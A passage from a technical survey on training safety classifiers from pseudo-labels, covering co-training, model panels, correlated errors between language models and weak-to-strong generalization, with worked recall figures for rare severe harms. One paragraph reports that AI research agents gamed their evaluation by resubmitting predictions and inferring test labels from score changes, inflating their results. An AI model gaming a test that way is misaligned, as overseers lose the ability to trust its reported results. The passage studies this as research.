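In this case, self-training lowered recall for posts with no explicit mention of suicide. Mistaking these posts for suicidal thoughts causes false alarms if a classifier is meant to flag only explicit risk. A classifier meant to recognize indirectly expressed risk also needs to distinguish these posts from others.

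In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a user's score on a standard depression questionnaire, from 0 to 27, using the user's first week of messages to a mental health chatbot. They had questionnaire scores for 3,111 users in the training set. Low scores were scarce, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate scores for other users and kept only the low estimates. They then added pseudo-labels from their own model across the whole range of scores and updated them as the model improved, which brought the training set to 5,524 users.

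The average error, with every severity band counted equally, fell from 4.67 points to 4.26. Giving more weight to rare scores, with no pseudo-labels, reduced it to 4.31, so the developer could have had most of the benefit without self-training. The final system, which averaged two models trained with pseudo-labels, still predicted scores too close to the middle. It placed only 51 of 127 severely depressed users in the severe band, and only 1 of 29 users with minimal symptoms in the minimal band.

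Tieleman and colleagues don't give these figures for the model before pseudo-labelling, so it isn't clear whether self-training made it better or worse at identifying severe cases. The practical effect also depends on the predicted score at which a developer sets the alarm. The system placed another 56 of the severe users just one band too low, so an alarm at a score of 15 would have caught 107 of the 127.

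## Using a second classifier to catch the first one's errors

Altering the text gives the student a new version of each transcript, but the label still comes from a single classifier. A second classifier can supply correct labels where the first is wrong. This works only if the two make different mistakes, so much of the theory is about how different they need to be.

### Co-training

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to recognize the home pages of university courses. One used only the words on the page, and the other used only the words in links pointing to it. Each kind of information is called a view.

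1. Both classifiers train on the labelled pages, each using its own view.
2. Each classifier scores a pool of 75 unlabelled pages. It labels the page it most confidently considers a course page and the three it most confidently considers something else.
3. These pages join the labelled set, and new ones refill the pool.
4. The cycle repeats 30 times.

The labelled set started with 12 pages, three of them course pages. The table gives average error rates over five runs.

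| Classifier | 12 labels only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Labeling every page "not a course page" would have given an error rate of 22%. The one-to-three ratio in step 2 roughly matched the true proportions, so a developer who copied the method where 1% of inputs are harmful would need about 99 "safe" labels for every "harmful" one.

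The theory behind co-training assumes that each view is sufficient, meaning that a good enough classifier could find the right label from that view alone. It also assumes that the views are independent given the label, so among harmful transcripts, one view gives no information about what the other contains, and the same holds among safe ones.

A safety classifier could use the user's messages as one view and the AI system's replies as the other, but both conditions would probably fail. A disguised request may look harmless until the reply reveals what it was for, so the messages alone aren't sufficient. The views also aren't independent, because a cover story in the request, such as a claim to be writing a novel, usually shapes the reply. Blum and Mitchell had doubts about independence even for web pages, where different people write the page and the links to it.

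If both conditions do hold, co-training can start from a very weak classifier. The first classifier's mistakes are then random noise from the point of view of the second, and the second can learn despite them as long as

miss rate + false alarm rate < 1

In the running example, the classifier misses 90% of severe cases and raises false alarms on 0.5% of safe transcripts. These rates add up to 0.905, which is less than 1, so severe cases are still labeled "harmful" more often than safe transcripts are (10% versus 0.5%). If the second view clearly separates severe cases from safe ones, the second classifier would score them at about 0.10 and 0.005, and flagging everything above 0.05 would catch every severe case. In practice, the developer would have only about five "harmful" labels for training it.

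### Using disagreement to limit the error

Two classifiers can also help a developer estimate errors without human labels. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001) that the rate at which two classifiers disagree gives an upper bound on their error rates, provided the views are independent given the label. The result also covers classifiers that decline to label some examples, as happens with a confidence cut-off.

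Let *d* be the first classifier's rate of "safe" labels among the transcripts that the second labels "harmful", leaving out those that the first doesn't label. With enough data, the result is approximately

first classifier's miss rate ≤ d / (1 − 2d)

If *d* is 10%, the first classifier misses at most 12.5% of the harmful transcripts it labels. This limit holds only if *d* and the corresponding figure for "safe" labels are both below one half. The developer still needs a few human labels to tell which class is which, because two classifiers that both swapped "harmful" and "safe" would agree just as often.

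The result follows from independence. If the second classifier's "harmful" labels are all correct, whether a harmful transcript gets one doesn't depend on how easy it is for the first classifier to detect. The transcripts with these labels therefore work like a random sample of harmful transcripts, and *d* equals the first classifier's miss rate. Dividing by 1 − 2*d* allows for mistakes by the second classifier.

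Two identical classifiers never disagree, so the formula gives a miss rate of zero even if both miss 26.5% of harmful transcripts. The formula can also fail when neither classifier copies the other. Suppose both use the confidence cut-off from the earlier example, which kept 300 correct "harmful" labels and labeled 170 harmful transcripts "safe". Suppose also that they have the same error rates on each kind of harm, but that their errors are independent within each kind. Then *d* is about 11% and the formula gives a limit of 15%, while the true miss rate is 36%.

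Of the second classifier's 300 "harmful" labels, 285 are on overt harm, which the first classifier also classifies easily. The labels therefore provide little evidence about how often the first classifier misses disguised or severe cases.

### Either classifier or both

The developer must also decide what to do when the classifiers disagree. They can record a transcript as "harmful" if either classifier flags it, or only if both do. The table shows how many of the 50 severe cases each rule would miss on average if the first classifier misses 90% of them.

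| Second classifier | Either may flag | Both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the same 90% | 45 | 45 |
| Misses 90%, independently | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| Misses 30%, independently | 13.5 | 46.5 |

Under the first rule, a severe case goes undetected only if both classifiers miss it, so the second row is 50 × 0.9 × 0.9. A second classifier that is just as weak on severe harm catches only 4.5 more cases, even if its errors are fully independent of the first one's. One that is better at detecting severe harm catches 31.5 more.

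Requiring both classifiers to agree lowers recall unless the second catches everything the first does. Recall falls further when two weak classifiers are independent, because they rarely catch the same case. Of 50 severe cases, an average of only 0.5 would get the label "harmful", a recall of 1%.

This rule is still tempting because it removes false alarms. The results below, for all 100,000 transcripts, assume that the two classifiers have the same error rates on every kind of transcript and err independently within each kind.

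| Rule | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 73.5% | 60% | 495 |
| Either may flag | 86% | 47% | 988 |
| Both must flag | 61% | 99.6% | 2 |

The developer could instead discard every transcript on which the classifiers disagree. That would remove 9 severe cases from the training data and leave 40.5 labelled "safe" and 0.5 labelled "harmful". The ratio would be 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 when using one classifier.

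The roughly 1,240 discarded transcripts would be worth showing to people, because severe cases would be about 15 times as common among them as in the whole pool.

### When the classifiers stop helping each other

Full independence is more than co-training needs. Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced it with a condition similar to the expansion assumption of Wei and colleagues. For any set of harmful transcripts that each classifier might be confident about, they require

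share with exactly one confident ≥ ε × min(share with both confident, share with neither)

where ε is a fixed number above zero. Transcripts on which only one classifier is confident are the ones from which the other can learn. If there are always enough of them, confidence spreads over repeated rounds until the classifiers recognize almost all harm.

An isolated group of severe cases breaks this condition. If both classifiers have learned all the overt and disguised harm, but neither can recognize the severe cases from its own view, there are no transcripts left on which one could help the other. The theorem also assumes that the classifiers are never both confident and wrong about an example. When Balcan and colleagues dropped that assumption in simulations, accuracy on negative examples fell as co-training continued.

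Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, studied a version in which each classifier trains only on the human labels and the other's pseudo-labels. Given enough human labels to start with, they prove that a classifier's error limit falls below its initial error rate if

average disagreement > other classifier's average error + half of its own initial error

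The disagreement is between the newly trained classifier and earlier versions of the other one. In the running example, each classifier has an error rate of 0.76%, so they would need to disagree on more than 1.14% of transcripts. Two classifiers with independent errors within each kind of transcript disagree on 1.24%, which is just enough if that level of disagreement lasts. About 985 of the 1,240 disagreements are over safe transcripts and only 9 over severe cases, so co-training could satisfy this condition and reduce total error mainly by removing false alarms.

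As the classifiers train on each other's labels, they disagree less. Wang and Zhou prove that disagreement and error rates both level off after a number of rounds, which explains why co-training stops improving. If the classifiers no longer disagree at all, co-training becomes ordinary self-training.

The same thing can happen in co-teaching, a method for training two neural networks on noisy labels. For each batch, each network selects the examples on which it has the smallest loss, and the other network trains on them. A small loss suggests a correct label, because networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones. The networks start with different random weights, but they train on much the same examples, and their predictions gradually converge. Some later versions train only on examples where the two networks' predictions differ.

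Choosing examples by small loss is risky when the harm is rare. If a network gives a severe case a 0.10 probability of being harmful, the correct label "harmful" has a loss of 2.30 and the wrong label "safe" has a loss of 0.11. The network would therefore pass the case on to the other classifier only if it were mislabeled.

### Several heads in one network

MultiMatch, which Dinută and colleagues tested on safety data, uses three classification heads in one network. Each head trains on pseudo-labels from the other two.

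- If both of the other heads have given stable predictions over earlier training and they agree, the example gets full weight.
- If only one has been stable, the example gets a separate weight that the developer sets.
- If neither has been stable, or both have but they disagree, the example is left out.

At least one of the two heads must also reach a confidence cut-off. The second rule lets one head provide a training label for a difficult example to another without requiring full agreement. This could keep some of the severe cases that a strict consensus rule would lose, but only if a head's predictions on them are stable and correct.

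The results are mixed. With 2,000 human labels and language-model rewrites, MultiMatch beat the two single-head methods on WildGuard prompts by no more than 0.002 in F1. On model responses from another safety dataset, Aegis 2.0, its F1 was 0.683, compared with 0.636 and 0.641 for the single-head methods. But with back-translated text, MultiMatch and FixMatch both scored 0.621 on those responses. MultiMatch also sets its cut-offs differently from FixMatch, so the extra heads may not have caused the gains.

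Heads that share most of a network also receive the same features. If those features make a disguised threat look like ordinary conversation, all three heads are likely to miss it. In the image experiments by Chen and colleagues, two heads that supplied labels to each other were barely more accurate than FixMatch.

### Four different models label nine million tweets

One way to keep classifiers different is to use different kinds of model. *SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) used four kinds to label more than nine million tweets, a method called democratic co-training. The simplest counted how often words and word pairs appeared in offensive tweets, and the most advanced was BERT. All four first trained on OLID, the human-labelled set of tweets that Leite and colleagues later used. Each model then scored the new tweets, and the researchers recorded the average and spread of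 the four scores.

The average gives every model the same influence, although BERT was much better than the others. Its macro-F1 for detecting offensive tweets was 0.816, while the other three scored between 0.662 and 0.684. If BERT gave an implicit threat a score of 0.9 and the others gave it 0.2, the average would be only 0.375. The spread of the scores would at least show that the models disagreed.

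The four models also learned from the same labels. OLID's tweets came from keyword searches, so its offensive tweets tend to be explicit. Rosenthal and colleagues collected their new tweets with common words such as "the" and "of" to include more implicit offence. But using different architectures can't make up for examples missing from the models' shared training data.

About 16% of the tweets in the new training set are labeled "offensive", although Rosenthal and colleagues note that fewer than 3% of random tweets are offensive. Labeling errors may not explain the whole gap, because they dropped tweets with links, which are less often offensive, and OLID counts any swearing as offensive. But if the true share in this pool were 6%, at least 60% of the "offensive" labels would be wrong. The seed data may have caused such errors, since about a third of OLID is offensive and all four models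 were trained on that mix.

Adding the new data to OLID still improved two models on OLID's test set. The improvement was largest on finer distinctions, such as whether an insult targets a person or a group, where human labels were scarce. The test set came from the same keyword search as the seed labels, so results on it can't show whether the models also got better at recognizing implicit offence.

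### Language models make similar mistakes

A developer might expect language models from different companies to make more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

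| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%.

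These percentages don't apply directly to safety labels. When the only labels are "harmful" and "safe", two classifiers that are both wrong about a transcript always give it the same wrong label. The relevant figure is therefore how often both are wrong about the same transcript.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers this. For two classes and hard labels, it is

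similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed value is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected value is what that share would be if models with the same accuracies made independent errors. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

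Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models and found that more accurate models were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. The questions were multiple-choice and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the effect may differ in size for newer models and for safety labels. They also found that a student gains more from a teacher whose errors differ from its own.

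An overall similarity score could hide shared errors on severe harm. The two classifiers in the running example have a similarity of 0.178 if their errors are independent within each kind of transcript. If they missed the same 45 severe cases and nothing else changed, the score would rise only to 0.184, because severe cases are a small share of the data. A developer would need to measure shared errors on severe cases separately.

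Shared errors also make it harder to check labels with another model. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they made the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from other models. The graders gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. This was partly because more similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

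### Panels of models for safety labels

Developers already use panels of models to label safety data. According to Dinută and colleagues, people and a jury of language models annotated the 34,000 examples in Aegis 2.0. The Qwen team combined votes from several of its own models to label data for Qwen3Guard, but models from one family are particularly likely to share errors. Both projects used human labels, which can reveal some of the mistakes that a whole panel makes.

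Majority voting by a panel of classifiers can fail on severe cases even when their errors are independent, though most concerns about panels are about shared errors. The table assumes three classifiers like the one in the running example, with independent errors within each kind of transcript.

| Rule | Recall, overt | Recall, disguised | Recall, severe | Recall, all harm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
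| One classifier | 90% | 40% | 10% | 73.5% | 60% |
| At least two of three flag | 97% | 35% | 3% | 77% | 99% |
| Any of three flags | 99.9% | 78% | 27% | 91% | 38% |

A majority vote strengthens whatever most members tend to do. It improves recall on overt harm, which each member usually catches, and lowers recall on severe harm, which each member usually misses. The panel's labels would score better than one classifier's on overall recall and precision, even though recall on severe harm would have fallen by more than two-thirds. If the three classifiers made identical errors, the second and third rows would match the first.

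Labeling a transcript harmful when any member flags it would improve recall on severe harm, but about 62% of the "harmful" labels would then be wrong. The rule also helps less as the members' errors become more alike. One member with much better recall on severe harm would help more than several members that make similar errors, as long as the others couldn't outvote it.

Islam and Surdeanu used a different check when they had GPT-4o-mini mark the words that make a prompt safe or unsafe. They asked the same model two leading questions, one assuming the prompt was safe and the other assuming it was unsafe. They kept the marked words only if the model accepted the correct assumption and rejected the wrong one. They report that the resulting labels generalized better than those from a jury of language models.

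However, they already knew which prompts were safe and needed only the explanations. On unlabelled transcripts, a developer could ask both questions and discard any transcript for which the model accepted both assumptions. This would remove labels that depend on how the question is worded, but not confident mistakes. A model that mistakes a disguised threat for ordinary conversation could accept "safe" and reject "unsafe" as firmly as it would for a harmless transcript.

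## When a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels

A student model that is more capable than its teacher can also correct the teacher's mistakes. It may have learned enough about threats and abuse from its general training to recognize a harmful transcript that the teacher labelled "safe", even while training on that label. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization, and it matters whenever a developer uses an existing classifier to label data for a larger one.

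### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea of training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

1. A small model trained on true labels and then labelled new examples.
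2. A larger model trained on the small model's labels.
3. A second copy of the larger model trained on true labels, to show how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They measured success by how much of the difference between the small model and the second copy the student made up:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student with true labels − teacher)

In a side experiment with photographs, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, a student trained on its labels was 64.2% accurate, and the same student trained on true labels was 74.9% accurate. The student trained on the teacher's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the student trained on true labels, or 41.5% of the gap. A less capable student recovered 58% of its gap but was only 60.7% accurate, because it could reach no more than 63.7% with true labels. The share recovered can therefore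 be high simply because the gap is small.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% with the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% in some cases where teacher and student were close in size |
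| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

A reward model predicts which of two chatbot responses people will prefer. Of the three tasks, reward modeling had the worst results, and it is probably the closest to safety classification because it depends on human judgments of real conversations. Training the student on the text of the conversations beforehand, without labels, added roughly 10 to 20 points.

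### The confidence loss and bootstrapping

To make students copy fewer mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which mixes self-training into the ordinary training. The target for each example becomes

target = (1 − α) × teacher's score + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Early in training, α, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the teacher gives a harmful transcript a score of 0.10 and the student gives it 0.70. In ordinary training the target is 0.10, so the student's score falls. With α at 0.75, the student's 0.70 is rounded to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, and the student's score rises. But if the student scores the transcript at 0.30, which rounds to 0, the target is 0.025, even lower than the teacher's score. Like any hard pseudo-label, the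 rounded prediction reinforces the student's answer whether it is right or wrong.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students.

The method relied on these benchmarks having equal numbers of examples in each class. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded to 1. If 1% of transcripts were harmful, this would mark 16 transcripts as harmful in a random batch of 32, though most such batches would contain none. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the proportion from the teacher's labels when classes are unequal, but they also report that confidence losses did badly on highly imbalanced data.

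Bootstrapping replaces one large step from teacher to student with several smaller ones. The small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved results on chess, where students had learned little from much smaller teachers. It helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling.

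Several methods from earlier sections helped little here. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Training the student to answer consistently on rephrased text did not improve results on the benchmarks tested.

### When the student corrects mistakes and when it copies them

All the students in these experiments copied some of their teachers' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data was over. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that point requires true labels.

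*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* distinguishes two ways a student can improve on its teacher. In pseudo-label correction, the student gives the right answer on examples the teacher mislabelled. In coverage expansion, it does well on examples the teacher left unlabelled, such as those below a confidence cut-off. The theorem on correction divides the data into groups whose members all have the same true label, and it makes three main assumptions about each group.

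- The teacher mislabels fewer than half of the examples it labels.
- The correctly labelled examples have enough mislabelled neighbours (a form of the expansion assumption).
- The student fits the teacher's labels fairly well and usually gives neighbours the same label.

Correctly labelled neighbours then make the weaker model's mistakes hard for the stronger model to copy, as in the theorem of Wei and colleagues. In the running example, the "harmful" class as a whole meets the first condition. But if each kind of harm is a separate group, only overt harm meets it, because the classifier mislabels most disguised and severe cases.

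Coverage expansion has a similar weakness. The confidence cut-off in the running example left nine severe cases unlabelled. Of the other severe cases, 40 are labelled "safe" and one is labelled "harmful". If these are the nearest neighbours of the nine unlabelled cases, the student will probably mislabel all nine as "safe" too.

The researchers tested the theory on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used a language model's representation of the text.

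| True class | Teacher's error | Student's error, same reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student's figures are the worst of five runs. The student made fewer errors than the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones, where the measured expansion was weaker. The average error across the two classes still fell from 22% to 19.5% on labelled reviews. If the positive reviews had been harmful transcripts, recall would have dropped from 67% to 65% while average accuracy improved.

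Whether the student can learn more than the rule depends on how it represents text. A student that only counted words could reproduce the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and would learn nothing more. A safety classifier trained on labels from a keyword filter could fail in the same way.

### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure the improvement by how far the student ends up from the labels it trained on, a distance they call the misfit. They prove that

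student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Error here is the average squared distance from the truth, and misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. In the proof, each possible set of predictions is a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the teacher. If the truth is also reachable, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

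This argument requires the student to find the nearest point exactly and to be able to represent the truth. Any blend of two possible students must also be a possible student, which is true when training changes only a network's last linear layer. Charikar and colleagues relax the first two requirements by adding error terms, which shrink as the student improves and the number of pseudo-labels grows.

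Their theorem covers numerical predictions with squared loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to classification with cross-entropy. But the usual way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities breaks the blending requirement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement and the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Its result holds on average over repeated training runs and includes an error term that can cancel the gain. The term disappears if the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced it, which may explain why combining several teachers often helps.

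Misfit can include disagreements where the student is wrong, as well as corrections. If a student labels all 50 severe cases "safe", it introduces errors on the five that the teacher got right. If it also corrected 300 false alarms, it would still make 295 fewer errors than its teacher.

Two other results explain why more training on the teacher's labels can hurt. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear models in which teacher and student are equally capable. The student beats the teacher only when the number of pseudo-labels falls within a certain range. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. When the student had more features than the teacher, more pseudo-labels helped in some cases and hurt in others.

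*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student network whose teacher can recognize easy signals but only guesses on examples that contain only hard ones. With plenty of data, the student learns the hard signals from examples that contain both kinds, and early in training it corrects many of the teacher's labels. In the experiments, the student's error rose back close to the teacher's when it was trained until it fitted every label. A student safety classifier could learn some technical vocabulary from a request for help with a mass poisoning if the request also contained an open threat. Severe cases that never contain an obvious signal would give the student no such help.

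### Teachers with the same accuracy

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that choosing the most accurate of several teachers can be a mistake, because a student inherits only the errors that it can represent. In two cases, the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

These numbers would arise, for example, if the teacher's error had two unrelated parts of sizes 4 and 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with true labels. The student's error would be 2 + 1 = 3 if it could reproduce only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the teacher's 5, if it could reproduce only the larger part.

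Unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which teacher is better, however much of it there is. In another of Li and Cai's examples, a teacher's scores depend partly on a feature that the student can't represent. If the feature moves the scores closer to the truth, the student does worse than the teacher by ignoring it, with an error of 4.25 compared with 3.25. If the feature moves them further away, the student does better, with an error of 8.25 compared with 11.25. The teacher's scores are identical in both cases, so only true labels can tell the cases apart. The number of labels needed to choose between teachers depends mainly on how many teachers there are, not on the size of the student's representation.

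These results are for linear students and squared loss, but the practical lesson probably applies more widely. A developer choosing between two teachers could train a student on each one's labels and compare the students, rather than the teachers, on human-labelled cases, including severe ones.

### When the labelled and unlabelled data differ

The teacher's training data also affect which errors it passes on. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data in which an irrelevant feature usually appears with a particular class. In Waterbirds, a standard image dataset, waterbirds usually appear against water backgrounds and landbirds against land, so a waterbird against land belongs to a minority group.

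In a safety classifier, the minority class is "harmful", whereas a minority group consists of transcripts that break the usual pattern, such as harmful requests in polite, academic language or harmless questions full of violent words. Both classes can contain minority groups.

Liu and colleagues first analyse a linear model in which teacher and student can both represent the truth, but the student separates relevant from irrelevant features more efficiently. The formula is simplest when the two models represent the groups in completely different ways, the student has unlimited pseudo-labels, and the test data contain equal shares of both groups. The student's gain over the teacher is then proportional to

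k + D × [(0.5 − ℓ)² − (u − ℓ)²]

- ℓ is the minority group's share of the teacher's labelled data, and *u* is its share of the unlabelled data.
- *k* is the number of dimensions in which the teacher represents the groups.
- *D* measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's representation, compared with the spread within each group.

For example, suppose that ℓ = 0.4, *k* = 1 and *D* = 20.

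| Minority share of unlabelled data | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.6 |

The gain is largest when the two shares are equal. In the last row, the student is worse than its teacher no matter how many pseudo-labels are added. If the two models represent the groups similarly, the best share of unlabelled data can differ from the labelled share.

They then tested these predictions on four image datasets, including Waterbirds, using teacher-student pairs drawn from five pretrained networks and training only the last layer. The minority group made up 0% to 5% of the original training data. When the teacher had trained on balanced groups, adding more of the minority group to the unlabelled data increased the student's gain. When the teacher had trained on the original, unbalanced data, the student gained if its unlabelled data were equally unbalanced, but the gain shrank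 as those data became more balanced. This is probably because such a teacher labels the minority group badly, so each extra minority example is likely to be mislabelled.

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an example belongs to. After the usual training, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the teacher's labels for those, using a different loss:

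loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here *p* is the student's probability for the teacher's label, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Higher values of *q* weaken the effect of labels that have low probability under the student.

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The table shows the mean relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training.

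| Dataset | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Faces (age and gender) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Objects and backgrounds | 11.7% | No clear worst group |

When the teacher's data were unbalanced and the unlabelled data were balanced, the remedy worked partly by removing minority examples. In that setting, retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.6 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 2.4.

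Both parts of the remedy could make severe cases harder to detect. The student might confidently label them "safe", and the new loss strengthens whichever label is more common. If the student can't tell the 50 severe cases apart, their score would settle at about 0.01 with *q* at 0.5, compared with 0.10 under ordinary cross-entropy.

The results are also relevant to enriched seed sets, in which developers include more harmful text than occurs in real traffic. The theory doesn't directly cover a seed set that is half "harmful" when only 1% of the pool is, because it varies the shares of groups, not classes. But enrichment usually changes the group shares too. In the running example, disguised cases are 25% of all harmful transcripts. Collecting seed examples by keyword search might lower that share to 5% of the harmful seed examples, while asking experts to write disguised threats might raise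 it to 50%. If the theory carries over, the student would improve less on its teacher in either case than if the seed set's share matched the pool's.

A smaller gain doesn't justify leaving disguised threats out of the seed set, because a teacher trained on more of them may be much better from the start. The image experiments suggest also adding disguised cases to the unlabelled pool once the teacher can recognize them. Adding them earlier could mostly produce more wrong "safe" labels.

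### AI agents search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported much higher scores on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a student on a weak teacher's labels. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and their main task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred.

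Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new datasets of mathematics and computer code. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker on code.

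The 97% is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the best, or worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this amounted to tuning the methods on the test set.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using data about which responses people found helpful. The method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and combines the label with the student's own untrained preference. It had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but it improved the production model's score by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the student's untrained preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that better questioning would have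 drawn out stronger preferences.

Some of the agents' methods also look risky for rare harms. One that recovered 75% of the gap keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representation, partly by checking whether similar examples share a label. In an isolated group of severe cases, this check would favour the wrong "safe" labels because they are the majority. The method also favours examples in crowded regions, so it might discard the whole group.

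### Average scores and severe cases

None of these experiments measured recall on severe harm, and the performance gap recovered can be high even if a student misses every severe case. For instance, a larger model that learns from the classifier in the running example could match a model trained on true labels in everything except severe harm.

| Type of error | Teacher | Student | Student with true labels | Gap recovered |
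|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed overt harm | 70 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Missed disguised harm | 150 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Missed severe harm | 45 | 50 | 10 | −14% |
| False alarms | 495 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All errors | 760 | 214 | 174 | 93% |

The student recovers 93% of the gap in accuracy but misses all 50 severe cases, five more than its teacher.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic, because the larger models' pretraining data probably included questions like those in the benchmarks. A student model's pretraining data may include much less about a new or highly technical threat.

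Their chess experiments offer indirect evidence about difficult cases. Models trained only on easy puzzles with correct answers solved more puzzles overall than they had without this training, but they did no better on the hardest ones, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language benchmarks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test sets. Correct labels for obvious harm may therefore help a strong student recognise some disguised threats, but a developer would need human-labelled severe cases to test whether the labels help with those cases too.

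## Labels a language model gives itself without human examples

A developer can also have a pretrained model label the data without a weaker teacher or any human labels for the task. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation because it aims to draw out a concept that the model already learned in pretraining. It is the limiting case of self-training because there are no seed labels, so the model can check its labels only against one another.

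### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the program hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the log probability that the model assigns to the hidden label. It then adds up these log probabilities. The weight α starts at 50. Contradictions are violations of simple rules that the developer supplies, such as the rule that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true.

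Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims.

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
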